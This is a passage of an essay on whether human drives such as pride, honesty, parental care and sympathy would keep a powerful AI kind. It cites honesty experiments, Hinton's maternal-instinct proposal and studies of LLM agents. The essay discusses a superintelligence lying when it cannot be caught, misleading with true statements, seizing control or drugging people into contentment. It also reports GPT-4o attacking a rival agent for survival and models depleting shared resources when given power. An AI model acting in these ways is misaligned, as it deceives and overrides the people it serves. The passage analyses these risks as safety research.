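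- If he only wants people to think him honest, he lies when G > pL.
- If he also takes pride in being honest, he lies when G > pL + c.

If lying gains a job applicant 10 points (G) and being caught loses him 50 (L), an applicant who cares only about his reputation lies whenever the chance of being caught is below 20%. If lying also hurts his pride by 20 points (c), he tells the truth even when nobody could catch him. But when he can't be caught, he would still lie to gain more than 20 points, and an agent with overwhelming power could gain far more from a lie than a job applicant can.

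### The pessimist and the optimist

The dialogue in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* is largely about whether conscience is real or just a disguised fear of being caught. The pessimist starts from a theory, popular among people Byrnes knows, that humans generally act to raise their future prestige and often deceive themselves about it. The pessimist concedes that the theory is not exactly right but thinks a superintelligence with that motive would end up brainwashing people.

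The pessimist then considers why Byrnes himself is honest. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist says this picture comes to mind only because getting caught seems at least faintly plausible. A superintelligence could think of lies for which exposure would be as inconceivable as "a static spinning spherical octagon", and then nothing would hold it back. The pessimist concludes that the approval drive can make people of similar power cooperate, because they can catch and shame one another, but it cannot make a superintelligence be nice to humans.

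The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. This can't be a scheme for winning admiration, because nobody can brainwash a cartoon character. The pessimist notes that some fans write stories in which their hero compliments them, but the optimist dismisses this as very uncommon.

If someone's pride and conscience depend on the approval of an imagined judge, that judge can't stop them from replacing him with a more indulgent one. A reader commenting on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* reports having done this deliberately. The reader used to be "pathologically selfless", but began seeking the imagined approval of a type of fictional character. They then felt proud of things they did for their own benefit, and the deaths of loved ones hardly affected them. This is one anonymous self-report, so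 it shows at most that such a change is possible. A machine that could edit its own mind might make the same change much more easily.

The pessimist allows that pride may guide people for a while, but says that in the long run it depends on real experiences, such as winning approval and getting caught. He claims that people's behavior deteriorates without social contact, and also when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist doubts that power always has this effect. He adds that if human decency does need occasional contact with people who might catch us, researchers could look for the mechanism behind this need and perhaps adjust it in a machine.

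The optimist's last argument is that Byrnes has misdescribed his own motive. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind. Yet when he is confident that he is right, he will disagree with people in public, knowing that they will be annoyed and think less of him. If he were mainly afraid of disapproval, the disagreement should bother him more than the lie. The optimist concludes that Byrnes is afraid of failing to be honest and correct, "especially publicly but also even privately". Fear of exposure would be a poor substitute for this motive in a machine, because a ruthless machine that feared exposure would wait to act until it had a very good plan.

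This is a good reason to think that Byrnes's honesty is not just fear of annoying the person in front of him, but a much weaker reason to think he would stay honest if nobody could ever catch him again. He has spent his life among people who could catch him, and he describes himself as more scrupulous and more neurotic than most.

Byrnes thinks some motives of this kind withstand extreme imbalances of power, but that "it's not automatic". He thinks whether they do depends on how the pride arose.

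### What people do when nobody can check

Experiments on private honesty can test part of this dispute. In 2013 the economists Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi published a study in which students in Switzerland rolled a die in private and reported the result. Students received as many francs as the number they reported, except that a six paid nothing. The researchers couldn't identify individual liars, but they could estimate from the reports as a whole how many people had lied.

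About 6.4% of the students reported a six, which paid nothing. Presumably nobody lied to get nothing, so these students were honest. Honest people roll a six one time in six, so honest students must have made up about six times 6.4%, or 39%, of the group. About a fifth lied as much as they could. Others seem to have lied partially, for instance by reporting a four.

Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019) pooled 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people took only about a quarter of the extra money they could have gained by lying, and higher stakes made little difference. In the Swiss game, where honest reports would average 2.5 francs and the maximum was 5, taking a quarter of the possible gain would bring the average to about 3.1 francs.

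Abeler and colleagues compared many possible explanations, ran new experiments to choose between them, and concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest. The wish to look honest explains why someone would lie but claim four francs instead of five, which would look more suspicious. So the pessimist is right about part of human honesty, but Glaucon was too cynical when he predicted that any man with a ring of invisibility would steal.

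The stakes in these games were low, and no particular person lost money when a student lied. Alain Cohn and colleagues (2019) tested honesty towards a person who would lose something. Their assistants handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at the front desks of banks, hotels, museums and other places in 40 countries. Each was a transparent case holding the owner's business cards and a shopping list, and most also held a key. Some contained about $13 in local money. Staff contacted the owner for about 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it.

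In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried a larger sum:

| Money in the wallet | Staff who contacted the owner |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| About $13 | 61% |
| About $94 | 72% |

If dishonesty hurt people's pride by a fixed amount, as in the job application, more money should have made them less honest. Apparently their discomfort at feeling dishonest grew faster than the gain. In a survey by Cohn and colleagues, people said that failing to return a wallet felt more like stealing when it contained more money. Staff were also more likely to contact the owner if the wallet held a key, which was useless to anyone else, so some evidently cared about the owner as well as their self-image.

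Fear of punishment probably explains little of why people returned lost wallets, because security cameras and witnesses made no clear difference. But pride restrains people only from acts they recognise as wrong. Many people who would have felt like thieves if they had kept $94 ignored a wallet with no money, although its owner had still lost a key. An agent that saw seizing control as rescuing people from their own mistakes might do it with a clear conscience.

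The pessimist can also point to a 2016 study by Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz, who ran the die game with 2,568 young people in 23 countries. Participants lied more in countries with more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud. The researchers measured these with data from 2003, when the participants were too young to have contributed much to them. The link is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people's private honesty depends on how those around them behave.

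All these participants grew up among people who could catch them lying, and the researchers removed that possibility for a few minutes at most. The results are good evidence that honesty doesn't depend on a real chance of being caught at that moment, but they can't show how honest the same people would be after 30 years in which nobody could catch them. The participants also weren't powerful, although the studies of moral identity suggest that pride can restrain people with modest power over others.

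### Two origins of pride

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes two ways a man named Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" way, Bob's friends or favourite celebrities admire connoisseurs, so he wants to be one too. In the "desire-first" way, Bob starts out loving wine. When he meets somebody who talks about wine with enthusiasm, his excitement turns into admiration for that person. He then feels proud of being a connoisseur because the people he now admires would approve.

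Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, similarly distinguishes values people learn because something has been paired with a reward from values they learn by imitation. Bob's love of wine could shape his values in the first way, and his friends' opinions could shape them in the second. Rigoli's subject, however, is how people come to value outcomes in general, not pride.

Byrnes thinks his own honesty is mostly desire-first. He hates being confused and loves working things out, and he believes this grew into pride in being honest and clear with other people. Any machine with goals would want to avoid confusion because it would get in the way of those goals. He hopes to make the machine also take pride in not confusing anyone else.

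Byrnes trusts honesty more when it comes from a love of understanding than when it comes from wanting a person's approval. A machine that wanted approval would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest. Programmers could try to stop its motives from changing while they were still good, but Byrnes doubts that the good motives would come first. A love of understanding doesn't depend on anyone's reaction, so gaining power would not obviously remove this source of honesty.

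The connection between this love and pride is less secure. Byrnes suspects that people's delight in a subject can spill over directly into how they imagine others see them. He used to think this happened because people mistakenly assume that others share their interests. If so, a very intelligent machine would notice the mistake, and its pride might disappear. He now leans towards explaining it as "cross-talk" between thoughts, which needs no false belief, but he is still uncertain and calls the question very important.

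Even if the method worked, an honest agent could still be unkind. A scientist who loves the truth might run a cruel experiment and report the results accurately. Byrnes suggests that pride in being compassionate can also arise desire-first, because everyone learns that it is good to have compassionate people around. But people learn this by needing compassion themselves. A machine that had never been at anyone's mercy might not learn it, and one that learned it while weak might find it less relevant once strong.

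Byrnes acknowledges that he may like the proposal partly because it would give a machine his own temperament. His pessimist calls it an absurdly complicated "Rube Goldberg" plan and doubts that it would stay stable under unprecedented imbalances of power or once the machine could modify itself. His optimist is encouraged that studying humans has turned up an idea nobody would otherwise have thought of, and hopes it is a special case of something simpler.

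*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's virtues need not resemble human ones, as long as they produce safe behaviour in the situations the AI actually meets where it could go rogue. Engineers would then not have to copy human motivations. But the essay acknowledges that an AI with long-term goals could still find a harmful plan that its virtues fail to rule out. An agent with overwhelming power would have far more such plans to choose from.

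### Should a conscience keep learning?

The pessimist's most fundamental reason for thinking that pride needs real-life anchors is what Byrnes calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". A conscience works through gut reactions trained by feedback, such as the sinking feeling that comes with the thought of a lie. A designer eventually has to decide whether feedback should keep training these reactions.

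If the training continues, the feedback can stop measuring what it was supposed to measure. People who reward a machine for honesty can reward only what looks honest to them, and new technology will eventually create situations in which lies look honest. In the job application example, suppose every lie a man gets away with reduces c by a tenth. If c starts at 20, seven such lies bring it down to 20 × 0.9⁷, or about 9.6, and he will then lie for a gain of 10 that he would once have refused. If he never lied, c would stay at 20, because he would never find out that lying goes unpunished, but a single temptation worth more than 20 could lead him to tell the first lie.

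If the training stops, its lessons gradually become outdated. Suppose a machine learned early on that honesty means not making false statements. If it later learns to predict exactly how each sentence will change a listener's beliefs, it can mislead people by choosing which true statements to make, without ever triggering its conscience. Byrnes used to associate stopping the training with keeping a machine from being ruthless, but he now says it produces things like phobias and risk aversion, not niceness.

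Computer simulations give reasons for both hope and fear about a conscience that works without an outside check. In *Value Internalization* (2024), social rewards train a simulated agent and also an internal model that can supply similar rewards when the social ones stop. The internal model kept agents from unlearning what they had been taught. But when an agent had internalised the rewards incompletely, the result resembled reward hacking, in which a program scores highly without doing what its designers wanted. A superintelligence would be much better than these simple agents at finding gaps in the values it had internalised.

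A reader of *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* raises the same problem about imagined approval. If what the imaginary judge approves of drifts away from what is good, no feedback will correct it. Byrnes answers that he has no plan for a safe machine yet and is only studying what brains can do. He believes that some people sometimes act on their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that those they care most about will despise them for it. If he is right, people can act on such motives without expecting real approval. But he also thinks these motives depend on a lifetime of experiencing approval, so the reader's objection still applies to an agent that has stopped getting honest reactions.

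Byrnes thinks humanity would face the dilemma even if nobody could build AGI. If he had to choose, he would mostly let the training continue, because people already live that way. He also hopes a machine could use foresight to protect the values it cares about.

Pride may give an agent little reason to preserve its present values. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes says that wanting to be the kind of person one's friends would admire creates no particular pressure to keep one's values, since friends may admire people who change. By contrast, someone who wants to impress a real person next year has a reason to make sure he still wants to then. An agent could therefore have more reason to preserve its desire to impress real people, which tempts it to deceive, than its pride in being honest. Byrnes notes as a partial exception that people's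 values influence whom they admire, which can mildly lock those values in.

Continued training is also the option that overwhelming power threatens most. Humans get their feedback from near-equals, who can complain and be believed. An agent that could control what people think would be training its conscience on reactions it had produced itself. The plan Byrnes currently favours tries to postpone this problem. He would build a machine that loves finding out the truth, have it work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI, and let it discuss its ideas with people but not act on them. People could then still disagree with it while its conscience was learning, though Byrnes warns that a sufficiently persuasive machine could talk them into almost anything.

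## Care for those who cannot answer back: children, animals and outsiders

A newborn cannot argue with its parents, shame them or leave them, yet most parents look after their babies devotedly. Conscience may need honest reactions from near-equals, but parental care seems to need them much less, which makes it some of the best human evidence against the pessimistic argument. In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, proposed building something like parental care into AI.

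### What triggers parental care

In 1943 the zoologist Konrad Lorenz suggested that a large head, big eyes and round cheeks make adults want to look after an infant. Melanie Glocker and colleagues tested this in 2009 by editing photographs of babies to make those features more or less pronounced. Students found the babies with more pronounced features cuter and felt more inclined to care for them. Crying also prompts care. In 2017 Marc Bornstein and colleagues reported that 684 new mothers in 11 countries tended to respond to their babies' cries by picking them up, holding them and talking to them.

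None of these triggers depends on what the baby can do in return. Sznycer thinks people weigh someone's welfare partly by that person's ability to help or harm them, which would make them give less weight to the welfare of the weak. But a baby's face and cries make people care more because they signal helplessness.

The triggers can also misfire. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's eggs out of the nest, partly because the cuckoo's rapid calls sound like a whole brood of hungry chicks.

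Researchers have found some of the brain circuits that affect whether mice attack pups or care for them. A male mouse that has never mated usually attacks any pups he comes across, but about three weeks after mating, when his own pups would be due, he looks after pups instead. In 2014 Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues identified a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that helps control this change. When they activated these neurons in males that had never mated, the males stopped attacking pups and groomed them. In 2021 Anita Autry, Dulac and colleagues found other neurons in the hypothalamus that made females neglect or attack pups when activated.

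These results fit the claim in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that the drives behind love and compassion start in the hypothalamus and brainstem. They also give reason for caution, because helplessness leads to care only in an animal whose brain is in the right state. The pup is as helpless in front of a male who kills it as it is in front of one who grooms it.

### How parental care fails

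Parental care usually favours the parent's own young. A ewe learns her lamb's smell within a few hours of giving birth and then butts other lambs away. Humans are more flexible and can care for a child who carries none of their genes. A 2007 study by Laura Hamilton and colleagues found that American couples invested about as much time and money in adopted children as other couples did in their biological children, though the adoptive couples had chosen to become parents.

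Parents can also withdraw their care. In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argued that a human mother's commitment to a newborn depends on her circumstances, especially how much help she can expect. Mothers without support have abandoned or killed newborns in many societies. In the late eighteenth century the Paris foundling hospital often took in more than 5,000 babies a year, and most of them died.

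Hrdy also describes a later scheme in Paris that encouraged poor women to stay with their newborns for about eight days and breastfeed them. The share who then abandoned their babies fell from 24% to 10%. The women were as poor as before, so Hrdy attributes the drop to the attachment they formed in those days. An agent that dealt with people only as entries in a database might never form such an attachment.

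Even devoted parents override their children's wishes, and sometimes they must, as when a two-year-old wants to play in the road. But as children grow up, they become able to argue and leave, and in many societies their parents will depend on them in old age. This gives parents practical reasons to start respecting their children's choices. A superintelligence would not have these reasons to respect people's choices, because people would never outgrow it in this way.

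### Hinton's proposal

Hinton presented his idea in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton said keeping AI submissive would fail because machines much smarter than people would get around any restriction. He said they might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. He proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" instead, because a mother and her baby are the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He admitted he did not know how to do this technically.

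*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) traces Hinton's idea from that talk to his 2026 lecture in Vienna. Between the two, he said that AI must care about us more than about itself. The paper turns this into a strict rule that an AI's own goals, however valuable they become, must never make it worthwhile for the AI to abandon its care for people. The mothers Hrdy described did not meet that standard. If she is right, ordinary maternal care gives way when it demands too great a sacrifice, so Hinton is asking for something stronger than the instinct he names.

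Geoffrey Hinton has become more openly doubtful that a protective instinct in AI would last. In 2025 he said that most superintelligent "mothers" would not want to remove it, because they would not want us to die. At the Starmus science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he questioned whether developers could create a protective drive that would survive in a system able to change its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

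His earlier argument is still good, within limits. A mother who cares what happens to her son would refuse a pill that would end her love for him and all her worry about him, because she can see that he would suffer once she stopped caring. Care for someone's future therefore gives an agent a reason to keep caring.

But the argument covers only deliberate changes whose effects the agent foresees. A machine might rewrite itself to think faster and accidentally weaken its care. It might also take the pill if its real goal was to stop worrying.

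*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarises an interview in which Hinton said that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control, because that is how to get things done, though it would push people aside only when its task required it.

### Replies to Hinton

Some critics reject the relationship Hinton describes. Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, told the same conference that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who runs an AI alignment company, preferred collaboration between humans and AI. Both approaches would give people more say than a baby has. However, to collaborate with AI, people would need something to offer it, and Hinton is worried about machines that no longer need anything from us.

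Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, favoured hardwired objectives with guardrails such as subservience and empathy, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. His plan resembles Hinton's, because hardwired empathy would work much like an instinct. They disagree mainly about whether AI could be kept subservient.

Other critics doubt that there is an instinct to copy. TechCentral.ie cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who objects that maternal instincts in humans depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine will care just because somebody asks it to, but it doesn't rule out code that does the same job as the chemistry. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* questions whether a maternal instinct exists at all and points to the social pressure on mothers, which Hinton had also mentioned.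 That pressure comes from other adults, so if it accounts for much of the care mothers give, programmers could copy the instinct perfectly and still leave out part of what protects babies.

*Should we align AI with maternal instinct*, an essay by a mother of two, describes nights when exhaustion replaces the instinct, and mothers who disguise domination as care. One commenter replies that a machine needn't get tired or have anything else to care about. The commenter also raises a harder problem, which is that many of a mother's wishes for her baby are for her own sake. For example, she may want to hold him close because she enjoys it, whether or not he does.

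In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes is unimpressed by the idea that AI must love humanity. He says love probably has its own brain circuit, but the engineering principles behind companionate love are "not interestingly different" from those behind the sympathy and approval drives. In each case, something about another person triggers a reward.

He is probably right about the principles, but two drives can work on the same principles and respond to different things. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes says that sympathy is multiplied by how important the other person seems. Suppose a stranger's distress causes 10 points of displeasure in someone who takes him seriously. An agent that finds him a hundredth as important would feel only 0.1 points. A superintelligence might well find people unimportant in this sense, since they could do so little to it. Parental care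 doesn't shrink when the child is weak, so a designer might want to copy what triggers it, even if love needs no new engineering.

### Pets and pigs

People already have nearly overwhelming power over domestic animals, and how they treat them varies enormously. Many owners pay for surgery to save a dog's life. A commenter on *Should we align AI with maternal instinct* jokes that cats are the best example of a weak creature aligning a much cleverer one, largely by exploiting human maternal instincts.

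People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, and probably a comparable number of farmed fish. Many American farms keep pregnant sows in crates too narrow to turn around in. The federal Animal Welfare Act does not cover animals raised for food, and the government does not apply the humane slaughter law to chickens.

| | Face or voice triggers care | Can retaliate | What the powerful gain by ignoring their suffering | Usual treatment |
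|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | Strongly | No | Sleep and free time | Devoted care |
| Pet dog | Strongly | Barely | Very little | Care on the owner's terms |
| Farmed pig | Yes, if anyone looks | Barely | Cheap meat | Confinement and early slaughter |
| Enslaved person | Yes | Only at terrible risk | Labour and profit | Exploitation, often with violence |

Dogs fare better than pigs, and the main differences are that people profit from pigs' suffering and hardly ever see it, whereas dogs live in people's homes. A balance of power cannot explain the better treatment, because neither animal can do much to us. Intelligence doesn't explain it either, since pigs do well on many of the same tests as dogs.

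Benefiting from animals also seems to change what people believe about them. In 2012 Brock Bastian and colleagues found that meat eaters credited cows and sheep with less of a mind when they expected to eat meat soon. The more they played down the animals' minds, the less bad they felt. The experiment involved one small meal, so it cannot show how long the effect lasts, but most people eat meat nearly every day.

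### Two ways to draw the circle wrongly

Byrnes describes two errors an agent can make in drawing its moral circle. It can leave out beings who matter, as slaveholders did and as a machine might if it cared no more about people than people care about bacteria. It can also include things that don't matter. A machine that worried about the happiness of teddy bears might spend resources on them that people needed. Byrnes cites Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the chatbot LaMDA, as a real example of the second error.

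He thinks the circle of those humans care about starts from inborn detectors for faces, ways of walking, the sounds of speech and soft touch. Experience then extends or narrows it. Someone who regards bees as little machines may begin to care about them after reading an essay or because her friends do.

Concern for others can also fade gradually instead of stopping at a sharp boundary. A reader commenting on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* imagines it fading with geographical or ideological distance. Someone ten times further away would get a hundredth of the concern if it fell with the square of distance, and a ten-thousandth if it fell with the fourth power. In the fourth-power case, a machine would still have some concern for everyone, but it could treat distant people almost as badly as if it had none.

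Programmers could build their own detectors from software that recognises human faces and voices. Byrnes leans towards tuning a machine to care about people but not animals, and letting animals benefit from what people want. He says people mostly want animals treated well "when it's costless". But treating farm animals well costs money, so such a machine might just run the farms more efficiently.

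### Why people look away

The temptation to look away can badly undermine sympathy, as a small example shows. Suppose a shopper sees a film of caged hens, and she has three options:

- Keep thinking about the hens and do nothing, which costs her 10 points of displeasure.
- Buy dearer eggs from better farms, which costs her 8.
- Think about something else, which costs her 1.

She thinks about something else. Making her ten times as sympathetic raises the penalty for the first option to 100 but doesn't change her choice. A stronger sympathy drive might not have made the Europeans in Hume's example any kinder if they had also found it easy to look away.

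Byrnes suggests several reasons why people still attend to suffering, including anxiety, love and the approval drive. If the shopper is proud of being compassionate, turning away might lose her 12 points instead of 1, and she will buy the better eggs. Power could also help, since a machine that could improve the hens' lives at a loss of half a point would do so even without pride. But it would still be tempted to look away whenever helping meant giving up something it badly wanted.

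The example assumes that sympathetic people only want relief from their own discomfort. The psychologist Daniel Batson disputes this in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), arguing that empathic concern makes people want the other person to be better off as an end in itself. If he is right, looking away wouldn't give them what they want, because the other person would be no better off.

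Batson and colleagues tested the idea in 1981. They had 44 women watch a student called Elaine apparently receive painful electric shocks. Elaine was really an actress on videotape. The women could offer to take her place. Some knew they could leave after two of the ten rounds, and others had to watch them all. To vary how much concern the women felt, the researchers told some that Elaine shared their values and interests and others that she did not. The table shows how many offered to take the shocks.

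| | Could leave early | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed unlike them | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed like them | 91% | 82% |

Like the shopper, most of the women who thought Elaine was unlike them left if they could. Most of those who felt close to her helped even when they could easily leave. The percentages are rough because each group had only 11 women, and other psychologists have proposed selfish explanations for the helping. Still, the result suggests that some sympathy persists even when people can easily avoid the person suffering. It also shows that a small difference can be enough to exclude someone, since the two versions of Elaine differed only in her answers to a questionnaire.

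### Slaveholders and the people they saw every day

Distance explains much of our indifference to farm animals, and Leopold never visited the Congo. But American slaveholders often lived within earshot of the people they enslaved, and some had grown up with them. Even so, between 1790 and 1860 slaveholders and traders moved about a million people from the older slave states to the Deep South, breaking up many families.

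Defenders of slavery avoided feeling sympathy partly by insisting that the victims were fine. George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, wrote in 1857 that enslaved people were "the happiest, and, in some sense, the freest people in the world". In 1851 the physician Samuel Cartwright had invented a disease, drapetomania, to explain why they ran away. Anyone who accepted his diagnosis could see escape attempts as symptoms of illness rather than as choices.

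Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and became a leading abolitionist, blamed "the fatal poison of irresponsible power" for the change he saw in Sophia Auld. She had never had a slave under her control before Douglass was sent to her household in Baltimore as a child. At first she was kind and began teaching him to read, but she stopped when her husband told her this was dangerous. Douglass wrote that she later opposed his reading even more than her husband did.

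His account is unusual evidence of corruption because it describes the same woman before and after she gained power. But she also gained a reason to please her husband and neighbours, who expected her to be strict. Her approval drive may have worked normally and pushed her towards cruelty.

Some slaveholders did see their victims as people. The philosopher Kate Manne argues that much cruelty depends on seeing the victim as human. Several Southern states passed laws to stop enslaved people learning to read, which would have been pointless if lawmakers had thought of them as cattle. Humiliation, too, only makes sense against someone seen as a person. If Manne is right, a machine could correctly detect every human and still treat some of them terribly, because it saw them as rivals or as people who ought to serve it.

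Opposition to slavery came partly from free people who had less to lose from ending it than slaveholders did. In 1792, Britons sent Parliament 519 petitions against the slave trade. People seem more likely to act on sympathy when doing so requires little sacrifice, which fits the way they treat dogs better than pigs. But the victims' power to retaliate also contributed to abolition, because revolts in Haiti and Jamaica made slavery more dangerous and expensive.

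### Contentment by force

Even an agent that included everyone in its moral circle and never looked away might treat people badly. Sympathy responds to how people seem to feel, so it gives an agent a reason to make them feel better, with or without their agreement. Byrnes's examples include putting unhappy people into machines that feed them pleasant experiences. He also mentions lobotomy, which cut connections in the brain's frontal lobes. American surgeons performed roughly 40,000 lobotomies, mostly in the 1940s and 1950s. Many patients became calmer but also lost initiative, and their doctors often called this success. Sympathy wasn't the only motive, because calm patients were also easier for crowded hospitals to manage.

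An agent can also misjudge what others enjoy. Byrnes notes that sympathetic people may try to give others what they would like themselves, as when a sociable woman throws a surprise party for a shy friend. Unlike the friend, a pet cannot complain. Breeders have given pugs flat, babyish faces that many owners adore, and many of the dogs struggle to breathe as a result.

Some writers answer that these are examples of bad care. In a column for the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Alison Gopnik suggests looking to parents, grandparents and preschool teachers for lessons on aligning AI. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) develops the idea, drawing on the writer Brian Christian's warning that AI might spoil us until we become passive. On this view, good caregivers try to raise people who can look after themselves and others. A machine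 with that aim would teach a child to cook instead of bringing every meal. But this aim has to be added to sympathy, because a child who never has to cook may be just as happy.

Byrnes relies on the approval drive to make a machine respect people's choices. The pessimist in his account doubts that this would be enough. If a machine wanted everyone to feel bliss and also wanted to follow social norms, it might gradually shift the norms until people accepted lives of drugged pleasure. It would not have to plan this, since human culture also drifts without anyone intending it. The optimist answers that a machine with foresight would notice the shift, and that its respect for people would give it a reason to stop.

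The optimist also argues that at some intermediate strength, sympathy should matter without outweighing everything else. An extremely strong sympathy drive would lead the machine to force bliss on everyone, while an extremely weak one would make no difference. The pessimist accepts this but points out that nobody knows the right setting. The right setting might also change as the machine grew more powerful, because a machine able to produce far more intense pleasure would have far more to gain by overriding people.

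### What care and approval each supply

An official who wants a town to admire her for its clean water can easily forge the test results instead of cleaning the water. If she cares about the residents, forgery gains her nothing, because their children will still fall ill. Care also covers people who have no opinion of her, such as babies and patients in a coma. Wanting approval gives her no direct reason to help them unless somebody else is watching.

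Now suppose the water is clean but the residents are miserable, and she could cheer them up by secretly adding a drug to the supply. Care alone gives her a reason to do it, but wanting their approval gives her a reason not to, at least if she imagines what they would think now and not how grateful they would feel once drugged. Wanting their approval can also keep her attention on suffering she would rather ignore, because she would be ashamed to be someone who looks away.

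The two drives can make up for each other's weaknesses only if they concern the same people. A planter who loved his own children and wanted other planters' respect had both drives, but neither protected the people he enslaved.

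## Which human findings carry over to artificial agents

The planters, kings and students in these studies had hormones, limited attention and a lifelong need for company, and many had rivals. A machine might lack some of these, so some causes of bad behaviour in powerful people may not affect a powerful machine.

| Proposed cause in people | Would a designed agent share it? |
|---|---|
| Hormones such as testosterone | No, though learning from success could have a similar effect |
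| Limited attention | Much less |
| Less need of others | Yes, and possibly more than any human |
| Fear of rivals | Yes while it has rivals, but not once its power is overwhelming |
| Flattery | Yes, if it wants approval or learns from people's reactions |
| Selection of the ruthless | Only if the people who choose machines favour ruthless ones |

In Bendahan's experiments, power had a larger effect on leaders with more testosterone, which a machine doesn't have. But a machine that learns from rewards repeats whatever was rewarded. If taking from others brings it rewards and nobody stops it, it may learn to take more.

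A machine might run enough copies of itself to talk to each of five million citizens, whom no minister could know personally, and that would remove one cause of neglect. But the powerful listeners in van Kleef's study could tell how their partners felt and were still less interested in getting to know them. A greater capacity for attention would not change that lack of interest.

Power can make an agent less dependent on others whether or not the agent is biological. Even Leopold needed soldiers and customers, but a machine could need less from people than any king did. It would then lose the practical reasons for treating them well, though whether it would also feel distant from them depends on its drives.

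A machine that people could still switch off might have reason to treat them as a threat. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports trials in which two AI agents were running out of energy. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the prompt called the situation a game. Two of Anthropic's Claude models never attacked, and one shared its energy in 83% of trials. So a threat to a machine's survival does not always make it aggressive.

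People already flatter machines. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes users who called the AI "Master" or "goddess". Some of them deferred to it on decisions as important as marriage. A machine that learned from such users' reactions could become as overconfident as a chief executive who is often flattered.

Finally, a machine can gain power without defeating any rivals, because its developers may give it power. They could choose a kind machine. In a simulation in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner et al., 2026), groups of AI agents most often elected leaders that aimed to maximise the group's reward. But a company might prefer whichever machine earns the most money.

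### How language models respond to rank

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn by predicting large amounts of human text. That text includes many descriptions of people responding to power, such as bosses giving orders and clerks apologising. A model could therefore reproduce human reactions to power without having the drives that cause them in people.

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) looked for four such reactions by having six models play 14 pairs of unequal roles, such as a school principal and a teacher.

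| Reaction to rank in people | Result in the six models |
|---|---|
| Leaders say "we" more and "I" less | Four models did this |
| Lower-ranked people copy their partner's style of speech more | No significant difference between ranks |
| Higher-ranked people are more persuasive | Persuasion succeeded 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points more often |
| People obey harmful requests from superiors | Models complied 2.0 to 3.7 points more often |

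GPT-4.1, for example, complied with 6.1% of unsafe requests from a lower-ranked agent and 9.8% from a higher-ranked one. These differences are small and mostly concern how models treat their superiors. The study did not test whether high rank made a model less kind. But deference is still a problem if people hope other machines will restrain a powerful one.

Models also react to unfair treatment. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, created 104 simulated people with varied backgrounds and personalities, and asked how willing each was to help, donate or volunteer. Some then received less recognition than others for the same contribution, or had to work harder to make it. This reduced their willingness to help, and the decline spread to agents who saw their choices. The finding concerns agents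 who were treated unfairly, so it doesn't show how holding power affects an agent.

In an earlier simulation, Campedelli and colleagues gave one model power over another by having them play a prison guard and a prisoner (*I Want to Break Free!*, 2024). According to *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025), assigning the roles was enough to produce antisocial behaviour. However, the models' training data probably included accounts of the Stanford prison experiment, so they may have been imitating those accounts.

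### Bosses and kings

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave some agents a real advantage over others. Four agents running the same model shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. After each round, the remaining money doubled, up to $120. Every $3 an agent took earned it $1 but reduced each agent's share of the remainder by 75 cents. The taker therefore gained a net 25 cents, and the other three lost 75 cents each.

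In one version, all four agents were equals. In another, one agent was a boss, who chose last but had the same $30 limit as everyone else. In a third, one agent was a king, who also chose last but could take everything left. In the final version, the king could first lie to the others about the size of the pool. Borah ran each version five times with each of 11 models. The table shows how many groups kept the pool going for all 12 rounds.

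| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who could lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| All 11 models | 52 of 55 | 36 of 55 | 15 of 55 | 7 of 55 |

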